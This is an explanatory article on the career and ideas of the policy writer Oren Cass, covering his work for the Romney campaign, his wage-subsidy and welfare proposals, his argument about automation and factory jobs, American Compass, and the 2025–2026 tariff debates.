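# Oren Cass: career, American Compass and the turn to technology policy

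## From Bain and the Romney campaign to the Manhattan Institute, 2005 to 2018

Oren Cass (born 1983) is an American policy writer and the founder and chief economist of American Compass, a conservative think tank in Washington that opened in 2020. In 2011 and 2012 he ran domestic policy for Mitt Romney, the Republican presidential nominee who lost to Barack Obama. He has since become one of the Republican Party's best-known internal critics, arguing that the party cared too much about free markets and cheap goods and too little about whether ordinary workers can support a family.

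Cass continued the quarrel on November 11, 2026, with an essay in the *New York Times* about a fight over the Republican Party's future after Donald Trump. He set the "new right", meaning Republicans who want government to shape markets for workers, families and domestic industry, against the heirs of Ronald Reagan. Conservatives replied over the next two days. Stoll (2026), in *Why Oren Cass Is the New York Times’s Favorite ‘Conservative’ Intellectual*, objected that Cass wanted Republicans to drop Reagan's national security strategy along with his economics. Ponnuru (2026), in *False Choices for the Right*, had some sympathy for each camp but doubted that either exists as Cass describes it. Ponnuru's reply appeared in *National Review*, which ran Cass's early policy articles in 2013.

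### Bain, law school and a summer job

Cass studied political economy at Williams College and in 2005 joined the consulting firm Bain & Company, where Romney had also made his business career. He worked there on and off for ten years, in the Boston and Delhi offices. Much of what is known about the next few years comes from *Conservatives and the Politics of Work* (Willick and Cass), a *Wall Street Journal* interview of November 2018. Cass took six months' leave to work on Romney's first run for president, which failed in the 2008 primaries, and then enrolled at Harvard Law School to learn more about public policy. In the summer of 2011, between his second and third years, he took a job with Romney's second campaign. By the end of the summer he was handling so many subjects that the campaign told him he had to stay. He became its domestic policy director while completing his last year of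 law school.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Biography for Oren M. Cass*, which accompanied his appearance at a December 2015 hearing, lists two degrees, a bachelor's in political economy and a law degree. Cass has no doctorate in economics, although his title at American Compass is chief economist. The title requires no license, and lacking the degree doesn't make his arguments wrong. But he has spent years telling economists that their profession misjudges trade and living standards. This is mostly a dispute between part of that profession and a policy writer trained in law and consulting, though his title may make it look like a dispute among economists.

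### The jobs book

A presidential campaign's domestic policy director gathers ideas from outside experts, drafts proposals, gets the candidate's approval and then defends the result. Cass did this job for the Romney campaign, covering health care, energy and trade, among other subjects, and spoke for the campaign in debates at Harvard and MIT.

The main product was *Believe in America*, the campaign's "jobs book", which Romney presented at a truck dealership in North Las Vegas on September 6, 2011. Cass's exact role in it is a little unclear. His official biography, American Compass' *Oren Cass*, credits him with "editing and producing" the book, while an older biography on Townhall says he was responsible for developing it. Neither says the ideas were his. Two prominent conservative economists, Glenn Hubbard and Greg Mankiw, became advisers at about the same time, according to The Christian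 Post's *Romney Produces Detailed Jobs Plan Ahead of Obama's Thursday Speech*.

The book had 160 pages and 59 proposals. In its *Fact Sheet* (2011), Romney for President sorted them into seven areas and promised five bills and five executive orders on the first day in office. On taxes, Romney would have cut the corporate rate from 35 to 25 percent, abolished the estate tax, kept personal income tax rates unchanged, and ended taxes on interest, dividends and capital gains for people with incomes under $200,000. He would have capped federal spending at 20 percent of GDP.

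The proposals on regulation were more unusual. Each agency would have a cap of zero dollars on added regulatory costs, so it would have to offset any new rule with equal savings from old ones. Mitt Romney for President's *Believe in America* argued that ten rules costing $10 billion each have an effect much like a $100 billion tax increase, whatever their benefits to society. Romney also wanted to repeal Obama's health care law and the Dodd-Frank financial rules, and to exclude carbon dioxide from the Clean Air Act.

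Romney called free trade essential to growth. He promised to put agreements with Colombia, Panama and South Korea into effect, finish negotiating the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact among Pacific countries, and found a "Reagan Economic Zone" open to any country committed to open markets. Under the heading "Confronting China", he promised to spend more on customs enforcement and trade litigation, punish unfair practices alone or with allies, and stop federal purchases from China until it joined an international agreement on government procurement. He would also label China a currency manipulator and prepare countervailing duties (tariffs that offset a foreign government's unfair help to its exporters) if China did not quickly let its currency float.

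Critics on the right disliked the book for different reasons. Reason (2011), the libertarian magazine, treated it as typical consultant's work, broad enough to escape blame and careful not to upset the client. According to International Business Times' *Romney puts China squarely in presidential race*, the *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial page found the plan timid and its China proposal the most troubling part, closer to a Democratic theme. Jon Huntsman, a rival for the nomination, warned Romney in a debate that this was no time for a trade war. Brookings' *Is Mitt Romney Pandering with his Hard-Line Stance on China?* judged most of the book to be standard conservative policy and called the split over China a remarkable development.

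The plan's China proposals point toward the views Cass holds now, while most of the rest is the program of tax cuts, deregulation and free trade that he later turned against. A campaign aide told National Review (2011) that the whole plan would bring about 4 percent annual growth and 11.5 million new private-sector jobs in four years. Those numbers rested on the theory that lower taxes and lighter rules produce growth, and that growth produces jobs. Cass spent much of the following decade attacking the idea that growth produces jobs.

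### When did the doubts begin?

Cass traces his doubts about Republican orthodoxy to his work on the Romney campaign. In *Oren Cass*, a podcast interview for the Carnegie Endowment (Bateman and Cass, 2026), he recalls preparing the standard Republican briefing on trade. Romney replied, "that's fine. But what are we going to do about China?" Cass went to find something for the candidate to say and found little serious thinking, among economists and especially on the right, about whether free trade was working for workers. He came to believe that much of Republican orthodoxy was dogma.

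He had told the *Deseret News* nearly the same story in late 2023, in KSL's *Is Romney's former adviser building the post-Trump GOP?*. In that version, the briefing is a PowerPoint presentation in the summer of 2011. The two versions differ over what Cass believed beforehand. In the 2023 profile, he had praised free-market globalism as a young man with a certainty he later thought unwarranted, and the campaign shook his faith in it. In 2026 he remembered having been unsure even then how his conservatism connected with "market fundamentalism", his critical name for the belief that free markets, left alone, reliably serve the public good. He may have smoothed the story in retelling it, and both versions could be partly true.

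The documents from 2011 and 2012 support some of this. China entered Romney's program within weeks of the summer job, and the hostile reaction suggests that few Republicans were asking the question. A 2012 campaign release held by The American Presidency Project attacked Obama because his Treasury had declined seven times to name China a currency manipulator. In a statement for the 2023 profile, Romney said he had relied on Cass's expertise on China for more than a decade. But these documents record a candidate's positions, which amount to a demand that China keep its agreements so that free trade can work. The only evidence that Cass doubted free trade itself in 2012 is his own word, given more than ten years later.

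By November 2018 Cass had made his doubts public, telling the *Journal* that policy makers had rightly seen how Chinese imports raised Americans' buying power but had ignored the harm to the labor market. If his break with party doctrine began in 2011, it was gradual. He still wanted an international coalition against China, and he faulted Trump for leaving the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the jobs book had promised to finish, and for "haphazardly slapping tariffs on Europe and Canada".

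### The Height of the Net and Rubio's speech

After the election Cass went back to Bain as a manager and wrote on the side. His 2013 National Review article on poverty, *The Height of the Net*, made his name. Its central idea is the "income gap", the difference between what a person gets from an entry-level job and what they would get in benefits without one. Cass thought the gap had shrunk so far that work hardly paid. He cited a Congressional Budget Office example of a single mother with one child, who has $20,000 of disposable income if she earns nothing and less than $30,000 if she earns $30,000. A year's work leaves her less than $10,000 better off because she loses benefits and pays taxes, which Cass counted as a 70 percent tax rate.

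Cass proposed that one federal agency pay each state a lump sum, the "Flex Fund", in place of dozens of separate programs. States could use it to design their own safety nets for people out of work, while workers with low hourly pay would get a federal wage subsidy on top of it. In one illustration, he shifted $50 billion, about 40 percent of federal spending on nutrition programs, into the existing tax credit for low earners. Total spending would stay the same, but working families would get cash instead of food stamps.

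The plan already differed considerably from the jobs book. Romney had wanted a smaller federal budget, whereas Cass said the issue was not whether taxpayers spent too much on the poor. He tied the Flex Fund to the number of people in need so that it could not serve as a disguised cut. If the gap proved too small, he would widen it by moving more money from the Flex Fund to the subsidy, a change he called a shift in who receives what share. People who cannot find or keep a job would lose from that shift, and how much they lost would depend on their state.

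Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator from Florida, took up the plan within three months. In *Reclaiming The Land Of Opportunity* (Rubio, 2014), a speech on the fiftieth anniversary of Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty, he proposed giving federal antipoverty money to the states through a "Flex Fund". He also proposed replacing the earned income tax credit, the yearly federal payment to low earners, with a "federal wage enhancement" that would arrive with the paycheck. Cass and Rubio also both cite a 35-year low in labor-force participation and 100 million Americans on food aid. The prepared text does not mention Cass, but Rubio credited him when taking questions afterwards, according to *From Marco Rubio, a new approach to ending poverty*, an R Street Institute column from the same week.

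The column also noted that Cass's plan moved money between its two halves to keep work worth more than benefits, while Rubio presented two separate programs and gave no rule for how the Flex Fund would grow. Robert Rector, a poverty expert at the conservative Heritage Foundation, expected liberal states to use the money for liberal policies, and The Daily Signal, Heritage's news site, added that states might waste money they had not had to raise themselves. From the left, Sharon Parrott argued that the wage plan would probably come at the expense of working-poor families with children, in a January 2014 post that CBPP's *One Anti-Poverty Initiative Both Sides Can Agree On* cites. The existing credit pays parents far more than single people, and Rubio promised to treat them alike, so parents would lose money unless total spending rose.

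None of this became law, but it gave Cass a reputation. In 2015 *Politico* named him one of fifty people transforming American politics and called him the "conservative poverty crusader", a phrase that Conservative Book Club repeats.

### Wages and clean air at the Manhattan Institute

That year Cass left Bain to become a senior fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York. According to his official biography, he wrote more than 15 reports there and testified before seven congressional committees.

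In *The Wage Subsidy*, Cass (2015) returned to low pay and compared three ways of raising it. He argued that a higher minimum wage helps the workers who get it but hurts the labor market by making them more expensive to hire. The earned income tax credit adds nothing to employers' costs, but the money comes long after the work. Cass claimed that a subsidy in each paycheck would combine the advantages of both. The usual objection was cost, which the economist Edmund Phelps had put at $185 billion a year in 1997. Cass answered that the government was already spending the money, and pointed to a Berkeley estimate of more than $150 billion a year in benefits for low-wage workers.

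But that money was already reaching the working poor. A family that loses $3,000 in food stamps and gains $3,000 in pay is no richer, even if it prefers the cash. For the swap to leave workers clearly better off, the old benefits must be worth much less to them than they cost the government. Cass made that claim in 2018, when he told the *Journal* that Medicaid, the public health insurance for the poor, seemed to be worth "maybe 25 cents" to the recipient for each dollar spent. If poor families value their coverage at close to its cost, they gain little from the swap.

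Another fellow at the institute, Scott Winship, attacked the premise, and the disagreement has continued ever since. Winship has said he repeatedly showed Cass that his measures of family well-being were unsound and that wages for the average family had in fact risen. He thinks Cass discards technical details that undercut his story.

His other main subject was the environment. In a 2017 *Foreign Affairs* essay, he criticized both those on the right who question climate science and those on the left who foresee imminent catastrophe. In the 2018 interview, he argued that it matters whose preferences regulators count, because an office worker earning $200,000 will accept a very different trade-off between clean air and factory jobs from an industrial worker earning $35,000. He said the Environmental Protection Agency puts a dollar value on clean air as though people bought it, and that for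 poorer households this value nearly equals their entire income. The agency's calculations therefore show such a family as much better off under a rule that may have eliminated a family member's job. Cass allowed that strict rules may have suited the 1970s.

Cass's point about paper gains is good but incomplete. It goes further than the jobs book, which had simply counted the cost of rules as a tax. But dirty air causes illness and early death, often in the industrial towns Cass wants to protect, and he did not tell the *Journal* how he would weigh those harms against jobs. By then he was arguing that policy makers dealing with clean air, Chinese imports and welfare all made the same mistake of counting what people consume and forgetting what they do for a living. He built his 2018 book, *The Once and Future Worker*, on that argument.

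## The Once and Future Worker and its argument about work and automation

In *The Once and Future Worker*, Cass (2018) develops this complaint into a theory of prosperity and a set of proposals for the labor market. Encounter Books published the book in November 2018. Yuval Levin, editor of the journal *National Affairs*, called it "the essential policy book for our time", and Jason Furman, a former chair of Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, wrote that it changed his mind on some issues.

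### The economic pie and the working hypothesis

*The Working Hypothesis* (2018), an essay in The American Interest adapted from the book, starts with the "economic pie", an image for national output that presidents have used since Truman. In this view, government should promote growth and, if some people's shares are too small, tax the larger shares and redistribute the money. Cass calls this outlook "economic piety" and grants that it achieved its aims. Between 1975 and 2015, GDP tripled, spending on programs for poorer households quadrupled, and people at every income level could buy more.

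Half of Americans born in 1980 earned less at thirty than their parents had at that age. A typical high school graduate's income now puts a family of four less than 40 percent above the poverty line, about a third of the margin in the 1970s. Life expectancy fell in both 2015 and 2016, the first back-to-back decline since the early 1960s.

Cass argues that people need to produce as well as consume, and that government can give a laid-off worker money but cannot redistribute the ability to earn it. He points out that unemployment doubles the risk of divorce, that fewer marriages form where fewer men work, and that children whose parents lose their jobs tend to do worse at school and later as adults. Those children may then become less productive workers, which lowers output in the next generation. GDP can rise for years before it reflects this damage. Cass's "working hypothesis" is therefore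 that long-term prosperity depends mainly on a labor market in which workers can support strong families and communities, and that policy should put that market first.

The hypothesis makes a claim about causes and a claim about priorities, and the evidence for the causal claim is thinner than Cass's tone suggests. It shows that losing work hurts families, but not that work matters more than everything else that shapes them. Cass also criticizes redistribution and education spending because both grew while wages and families got worse, yet he rejects the same kind of inference from timing when other people blame automation.

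Some conservatives thought Cass had misread the economic record. James Pethokoukis cited a Congressional Budget Office finding that middle-class incomes had risen nearly 50 percent since 1970. Michael Strain calculated that if GDP per person had grown by 1 percent a year over four decades, instead of 1.7 percent, it would be about a quarter lower. Cass had said in his essay that better income figures do nothing for collapsing families and communities, but that answers Pethokoukis and Strain only if lost work caused the collapse.

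The economist Donald Boudreaux attacked the contrast between producing and consuming in a December 2019 column for AIER, a free-market institute. He wrote that when Adam Smith called consumption the sole end of production, Smith meant that work produces nothing if it satisfies nobody's wants, however hard the worker tries. In Boudreaux's reading, Smith was not saying that consuming matters more. Boudreaux's example was a pie made of sawdust and maggots. He thought tariffs keep people in jobs by denying their customers better options, and he called workers protected this way "parasites".

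Boudreaux is right that effort alone has no value, but Cass doesn't claim otherwise. Cass thinks jobs can do good that no customer pays for, such as holding a family or a town together, and that the market therefore supplies too few jobs. In his column, Boudreaux doesn't weigh that benefit against the cost of a tariff. His point about dignity is stronger, because Cass says people respect work for showing self-reliance, and workers who know their jobs exist only because of the government may not feel self-reliant.

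### Factories, schools, borders and unions

Cass would change the conditions under which workers and employers negotiate, starting with environmental rules, rather than have government dictate the results. The Clean Air Act requires each new generation of factories to use cleaner technology than the last, and Cass would instead hold new plants to the standard that existing ones meet. He would also replace the years-long environmental reviews of major projects with short ones like those in Germany, Canada and Australia. He accepts that the air might become as dirty as it was in the 1990s.

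The economist James K. Galbraith (2019) answered in his *Foreign Affairs* review of the book that rules drive research and innovation, and that looser ones would not revive West Virginia's coal industry, where employment peaked in 1946. Coal is an easy case for Galbraith, but Cass has better evidence in studies that found the act's stricter rules for polluted regions slowed the creation of new plants there by 26 to 45 percent. Companies may have built some of those plants in cleaner regions instead, so the national loss is probably smaller.

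Cass objects that schools prepare everyone for college although fewer than one in five students moves smoothly from high school to college to a career. He would gradually shift the more than $100 billion a year in college subsidies toward students who don't follow that route. For less than the cost of one college graduate, he says, the country could give a student technical training, a subsidized job and a savings account with $25,000. His plan would mean accepting "tracking", or sorting students into separate paths while they are still at school.

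Galbraith wrote that the society Cass envisions, with tracked schools, weak social services and union-free factories, had already existed in the Jim Crow South. In *A Future That Works*, Cass called this absurd and complained that Galbraith's review did not tell readers what was in the book. The comparison leaves out legal segregation, the defining feature of Jim Crow. But Cass concedes that disadvantaged students would fill a disproportionate share of the career track. He would let students switch tracks, but much depends on how many could do so in practice.

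Cass argues that an immigrant with only a high school diploma adds more to the supply of such workers than to the demand for them, while a highly skilled immigrant adds only to the demand. He would therefore restrict low-skilled immigration, but he leaves the number of skilled immigrants open. He also argues that trade deficits matter because when factories move abroad, suppliers and know-how follow. He would build up American strengths in traded industries, punish unfair foreign practices even at the risk of retaliation, discourage foreigners from buying American assets, and support workers hurt by trade. He said this was not protectionism, though he later favored a tariff on all imports.

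Critics on the left objected to his plan for unions. American labor law forbids most forms of worker organization except the traditional union, and Cass would lift that ban. He would then change federal employment rules from a minimum into a default that workers and employers could bargain away. A retailer's staff might accept less than time-and-a-half for overtime in return for schedules set two weeks ahead. Galbraith replied that American workers are hurting because they have lost their bargaining power. The economist Suresh Naidu made a similar complaint in Boston Review's *Conservatives’ Newfound Interest in Dignified Work*, which faults conservatives for giving up free-market orthodoxy without embracing labor. The critics have the stronger argument, because a legal minimum protects people who cannot afford to refuse a bad offer, and Cass would let the parties waive it before anyone knows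 whether the new organizations are strong enough to replace it.

### Three dollars an hour

The most expensive proposal is the wage subsidy, which Cass had already recommended at the Manhattan Institute. *The Case for the Wage Subsidy* begins with the package that Wisconsin offered the electronics maker Foxconn for a factory with 13,000 jobs. Cass agreed with Wisconsin that jobs are worth paying for, but he would pay workers directly, through a "Federal Work Bonus" in each paycheck.

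The government would set a target wage of, say, $15 an hour and pay half the difference between the target and what the employer pays. Someone who earns $9 is $6 short and would get $3 more, about $6,000 over a year of full-time work. The same formula gives these results at other wages, assuming 2,000 hours a year:

| Employer pays per hour | Subsidy per hour | Worker receives per hour | Subsidy per year |
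|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $3.50 | $11.50 | $7,000 |
| $9 | $3.00 | $12.00 | $6,000 |
| $12 | $1.50 | $13.50 | $3,000 |
| $15 | $0 | $15.00 | $0 |

Cass expects the subsidy to create jobs as well as raise pay. If a person won't work for less than $12 an hour and the work is worth only $9 an hour to an employer, no job exists. With the subsidy, the employer can pay $9 and the worker can receive $12. The existing tax credit does little to create jobs or raise pay for people without children. A single person working full-time at the minimum wage gets $41 a year from it.

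Cass admits that employers could keep some of the wage subsidy by cutting pay. In his example, an employer cuts pay from $9 to $8 an hour, and the worker ends up with $11.50. The government spends $3.50 an hour, of which $2.50 goes to the worker and $1 to the employer. The worker's share, about 71 percent, is close to the roughly 75 percent that Cass says workers kept in studies of the American tax credit and a similar British program.

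The table also shows that when an employer raises pay from $9 to $12 an hour, the worker gains only $1.50 of the $3 increase. Dan Mitchell of the Center for Freedom and Prosperity objected that withdrawing the subsidy would punish workers whose pay rises, and the formula does work like a 50 percent tax on raises until pay reaches $15. Cass had complained in 2013 that the safety net imposed a 70 percent tax on a single mother's earnings. His subsidy rewards longer hours, since workers receive the full bonus for every extra hour, but it weakens the incentive to seek a better-paid job.

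Cass estimates that the subsidy would cost about $200 billion a year, roughly a fifth of what he says the country spends on programs for low-income households. He is less clear about who would pay. He calls the subsidy a way to pass gains from globalization's winners to its losers and says "high-income taxpayers will finance it". But he also says, as he did in 2015, that most of the money could come from the existing safety net, in which case the winners would pay little more than they do now.

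A more recent proposal, Economic Innovation Group's *Wage Subsidy* (2025), sets a target of 80 percent of the national median hourly wage, or $16 in 2024, and concludes that no earlier proposal got the design right.

### Why Cass does not blame machines

Technology enters Cass's work here as an excuse he wants to stop policy makers from using. If robots destroyed the factory jobs, that would mean nobody in Washington is responsible. He made his full case against blaming robots in *Is Technology Destroying the Labor Market*, an essay in the Manhattan Institute's magazine, City Journal.

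The argument about automation in The Once and Future Worker starts from the fact that the number of jobs equals total output divided by output per worker. If a machine lets five people do the work of ten, five jobs disappear only if output stays the same. Between 1947 and 1972, output per worker in the American economy rose 99 percent, enough to eliminate half of all jobs if total output had not changed. But total output grew too. Employment kept pace with the population over those 25 years, and the median man's income rose by 86 percent.

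Cass then applies this to manufacturing. From 1950 to 2000, output per worker rose 3.1 percent a year and total output rose 3.6 percent, so employment grew from 14 million to 17 million. From 2000 to 2016, output per worker rose about as fast as before, at 3.3 percent a year, but total output rose only 1.1 percent, and employment fell to 12 million. Cass calculates that manufacturers would have needed 18 million workers by 2016 if output had kept growing at its earlier pace.

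Cass finds other signs that automation has not sped up. Productivity growth in the whole economy slowed from 3.2 percent a year in 2000–2005 to 0.7 percent in 2010–2015. If machines were replacing production workers, those workers should be a shrinking share of manufacturing employees, but their share was 71 percent in 1982 and 70 percent in 2016. A 2017 paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research found that robots eliminated between 360,000 and 670,000 jobs over 17 years, but similar research on Chinese imports found yearly losses five times as large.

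Few now dispute the slowdown itself. In 2024, Cass dared economists to admit that manufacturing productivity had been falling since 2011. Boudreaux replied in Cafe Hayek's *And Yet Another Open Letter to Oren Cass* (2024) that he and Phil Gramm had already written about the decline that year.

But the factory jobs disappeared before 2011, and Cass's numbers for those years support his argument less. He quotes a Ball State University report which found that manufacturers employed 12.1 million people in 2010 and would have needed 20.9 million at 2000 levels of productivity. That implies output per worker grew more than 5 percent a year, well above the old pace. Cass notes that some of this growth may be an illusion, since official statistics can count a faster computer chip as more output. His main reply is that the same reasoning implies automation destroyed 7 million jobs in the 1960s, when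 manufacturing employment grew because output rose 62 percent.

The argument therefore depends on whether output could have kept growing. Galbraith thought that production follows spending, and that new American jobs come largely from new sectors and from services such as education, health and elder care. If people who have enough cars and washing machines spend their next dollar on a doctor, factory output will slow whatever the government does. Cass answers that Americans kept buying more manufactured goods, but other countries made a growing share of them. This supports his argument about trade, but it is weaker evidence of how much environmental rules, unions and welfare, which he also blames, held back output.

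Cass also thinks the two kinds of job loss differ for the people involved. A factory that automates is still there, probably producing more and paying its remaining workers better, whereas a factory that moves abroad leaves an empty parking lot. Hammond (2018), in *Oren Cass's Labor Theory of Value*, accepted this distinction and found the productivity data convincing. James Pethokoukis worried that the distinction would not hold, and that a future populist president could use Cass's reasoning against machines as Trump had used similar reasoning against trade agreements. Cass wants more automation because he thinks wages cannot rise without it. But his wage subsidy works against this because, as Galbraith pointed out, cheaper labor gives employers a reason to hire people instead of investing in equipment.

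### The 47 percent forecast

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that computers could replace workers in 47 percent of American jobs within a decade or two. Axios' *The problem with work* contrasted Cass's book with that forecast. Cass mocked the list of occupations behind the forecast, which rated school bus drivers among the easiest to replace. Few parents would put twenty children in a vehicle with no adult, even on a short route that never changes.

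His serious objection is that the estimate relies on short descriptions of whole occupations. Researchers at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, looked at the tasks people actually do and found that machines could replace workers in 9 percent of jobs. McKinsey, the consulting firm, estimated that existing technology could entirely automate 5 percent of jobs, though it expected machines to be able to do half of all tasks by 2055. Cass calculates that this would double productivity in about 40 years, a growth rate of less than 2 percent a year, which is slower than in the postwar boom.

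He also expects new technology to spread slowly. Forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, fewer than a tenth of American farms had electricity. He says digital businesses grow no faster, since Amazon took 18 years to go from $1 billion to $100 billion in sales, the same as Walmart. But Amazon had to build warehouses and deliver parcels, so the comparison is a poor guide to how fast software can spread on computers people already own.

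In *The New Yorker* in March 2019, Jill Lepore described Cass as fed up with "the robot hysteria" and quoted his view that automation should benefit all types of workers in a well-functioning labor market. Cass did not think the United States had such a market, so his prediction that machines would help workers depended on the country adopting something like his program. He rejected a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether they work or not, as a surrender, and Galbraith agreed with him.

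Cass wrote that if automation were making workers obsolete, productivity would be rising, companies would be investing heavily in equipment, and production workers would be losing ground to managers. In 2018 he saw none of these trends.

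## American Compass, tariffs and political commentary since 2020

Cass founded American Compass in early 2020 to persuade Republicans of his book's argument that policy should prioritize workers' ability to support a family. In Bateman and Cass, the 2026 podcast interview, he says he is "restoring" an older agreement that economic policy should serve families, communities and industry. He chose that word because Republicans were the party of tariffs for most of their history. He considers the party's free-market stance of recent decades an aberration.

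### A small group with powerful friends

In one of its first public statements, in September 2020, American Compass urged conservatives to reform unions and collective bargaining instead of fighting them. Marco Rubio, former attorney general Jeff Sessions and JD Vance, who had not yet run for office, signed the statement. Rubio and Vance did so years before they became secretary of state and vice president.

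American Compass is small. In 2024 it had 13 employees, took in $2.64 million and spent $2.24 million. Its early funders included the Hewlett Foundation and the Omidyar Network, which mostly support liberal causes. Both the Teamsters union and the investment company BlackRock sponsored its fifth-anniversary gala in June 2025, and Cass cites the pairing in American Compass' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) as a sign of the group's good faith. But Vance and Rubio were the main speakers, and sponsors of any politics will pay to attend an event with the vice president.

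Michael Needham, Rubio's former chief of staff and a former head of the Heritage Foundation's lobbying arm, became chairman of American Compass in 2024. A year later he was working for Rubio again, at the State Department. Cass was executive director for most of the organization's first five years. By the time of the gala, Abigail Ball had that job and Cass was chief economist.

### Rebuilding American Capitalism

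The fullest version of the program is *Rebuilding American Capitalism*, a 2023 handbook with about two dozen proposals. They include a ban on share buybacks, a tax on financial transactions, a monthly payment to working families and repeal of the law behind federal environmental reviews. In 2018, Cass had wanted only to shorten those reviews. In his foreword, *What Happened to Capitalism?*, he presents the program as a conservative task. The contributors range from Robert Lighthizer, Trump's first trade representative, to Ganesh Sitaraman, a former adviser to the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren.

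The best-known proposal is a 10 percent tariff on all imports, which would rise by 5 percentage points a year until trade balanced. Importers could not avoid it by moving their orders from China to Vietnam, because it would cover every country. Companies would know the rate was going to rise, so they would have a reason to start building American factories while it was still low.

A tariff may not close the trade deficit. A country runs a trade deficit when it spends more than it produces and covers the difference by borrowing from foreigners or selling them assets. A tariff makes imports more expensive, but if Americans save no more than before, the dollar tends to rise, exports fall along with imports, and much of the deficit remains. Tariff revenue would help a little by reducing government borrowing. Unless Americans also save more, the tariff rate could rise for years without closing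 the deficit. Samuel Hammond, who had reviewed Cass's book in 2018, contributed a memo to the handbook arguing that capital flows are the core concern, so its editors knew about this problem.

Cass answers that economists have been wrong about trade deficits before. On a podcast in February 2025, he reminded Paul Krugman, who won a Nobel Prize for work on trade, of a 1993 article in which Krugman wanted students to learn that trade deficits correct themselves. Krugman replied that if he had said so, it was naïve. His reply is awkward for economists, but it doesn't show that a tariff would correct trade deficits.

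The handbook also calls for a national development bank. Such a bank lends public money, or guarantees private loans, for projects like factories and ports that private investors avoid because the returns come too slowly or go partly to others. Repaid loans finance new ones. This is a change for Cass, who in 2018 responded to Wisconsin's subsidy for Foxconn by proposing to pay workers directly. Politicians will want the bank to pick projects in their districts. It will do good only if its managers find projects that are worth more to the country than to a private lender and turn down those that are merely popular.

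Sectoral bargaining, the third proposal, means negotiating pay and conditions for a whole industry at once. American unions usually organize one employer at a time, so a company that agrees to higher wages has to compete with rivals that pay less. If one agreement covers every trucking company, none of them can win business by paying drivers less. This partly answers the complaint of James K. Galbraith and others in 2018 that Cass would let workers trade away legal protections before they had the strength to bargain. Michael Watson of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies activist organizations, objects that union leaders have moved further left and that Cass's plans would strengthen them. Cass wants new kinds of worker organization partly for that reason, but he can't guarantee that workers would choose conservative ones.

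American Compass backs the program with its own measure of living standards, the "cost of thriving index". If houses double in size and in price, economists who adjust for quality record no inflation. Cass correctly points out that a family still has to pay twice as much if nobody builds small houses any more. But an index built this way doesn't count the extra rooms or better medical care as gains, so it will tend to show decline even when people would not trade lives with their grandparents.

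### How much influence?

Vance told the 2025 gala that the movement was "a 20-year project to actually get America back to common sense economic policy". In an essay for *The New Conservatives*, the group's 2025 anthology, Rubio wrote that a "pro-American capitalism" must become "our new consensus". Rubio had already borrowed Cass's antipoverty plan in 2014, so he is the best-documented example of a politician influenced by Cass.

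American Compass also counts about three dozen people from its network who took high-ranking jobs in the second Trump administration, including at the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the White House. The network includes staff, board members and a membership group of nearly 300, so the count shows that the administration hired people who agree with Cass, but not that he persuaded anyone. American Compass was also on the advisory board of Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for the next Republican administration, along with more than 100 other organizations.

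American Compass's influence on policy is harder to trace. In March 2025 the group recommended using the Defense Production Act to finance mines for critical minerals, and later that month Trump signed an order that, by the group's account, adopted much of the idea. Officials rarely draft such an order in a few weeks, so the White House may have been working on it already. Tariffs are even weaker evidence of the group's influence, because Trump wanted them long before American Compass existed. Cass calls them the policy that Trump "has most consistently campaigned on".

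The group's opponents take it seriously. According to The Hill's *This small but influential think tank is charting a controversial course*, Americans for Tax Reform sent interns to one of the group's Capitol Hill events to hand out leaflets comparing Cass to Warren. Norbert Michel of the libertarian Cato Institute attacked the handbook's chapter on finance in 2023. Michel (2026) attacked the vice president's economic agenda in *JD Vance’s Economic Agenda Is Just Socialism Wrapped in a Nationalist Flag*.

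### Who paid for the tariffs?

Trump announced sweeping tariffs on April 2, 2025, which he called "Liberation Day". Cass defended them that month but wanted them phased in. A factory takes years to build, so a tariff imposed in full within weeks raises costs long before it can bring production home. American Compass also wanted Congress to write a 10 percent tariff into law so that it would outlast Trump, and worked on legislation with Jared Golden, a Democratic representative from Maine. The Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs in 2026, as the Boston Fed's *The impacts of tariffs, then and now* notes. This supported American Compass's advice, because companies deciding where to build could not be sure which rates would survive.

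Cass defended the tariffs' results in his newsletter of November 6, 2026, three days after Republicans lost the midterm elections badly. In *The Real Economy*, Cass (2026) wrote that tariffs had a "very small" effect on prices, and he linked to three studies.

One is a column by the economist Caroline Freund, which WITA republished as *Foreign exporters absorbed nearly half of the 2025 US tariff shock*. Freund looked at imports from America's 50 largest trading partners and found that foreign sellers had absorbed 40 to 50 percent of the new tariffs by cutting their prices. For example, tariffs on Chinese toys and dolls rose by 28 percentage points, while exporters cut prices by 22 percent.

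Most other economists put the foreign share far lower. The NBER paper *The Pass-Through of US Tariffs* estimates that American importers paid 94 percent of the 2025 tariffs, compared with 80 percent in 2018 and 2019. *America's Own Goal*, a 2026 brief from Germany's Kiel Institute, also concludes that Americans bore nearly all the cost.

Freund thinks these studies err by weighting every trade flow equally, so that a textile category with $300 of imports counts as much as $82 billion of passenger cars. More than half of all imports fall into 186 of the 18,643 product categories. When she weights the flows by value, the result mostly reflects large suppliers with room to cut their prices. In her figures, the leading supplier of a product absorbed as much as 70 percent of the tariff, while suppliers with 3 or 4 percent of the market passed all of it on.

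Weighting by value makes sense for measuring how much the country paid. But Freund measures prices by what Tax Foundation's *Exporters Bore Higher Share of 2025 Tariffs Than Previously Estimated* calls unit values, the customs value of a shipment divided by the quantity. If American stores switch from expensive dolls to cheap ones, the unit value falls even though no exporter has cut a price. Her estimate could therefore be too high, and she also warns that it doesn't mean the tariffs made America better off.

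The second study looks at what shoppers pay in stores rather than what importers pay at the border. In *How Much Did Labor Productivity Gains Offset the Inflationary Impact of the 2025 Tariffs?*, Andrade, Barbiero and Silva (2026) estimated that tariffs added 1.4 percentage points to 2025 core inflation, which excludes food and energy, and that rising productivity subtracted 0.9 points, leaving a net effect of 0.5. Core inflation was about 3 percent that year, so the 1.4 points made up nearly half of it. Cass can call the net figure small, but it measures the effect of tariffs only if tariffs caused the productivity gains. The economists caution that their evidence is not causal, and the industries may have been getting more productive anyway.

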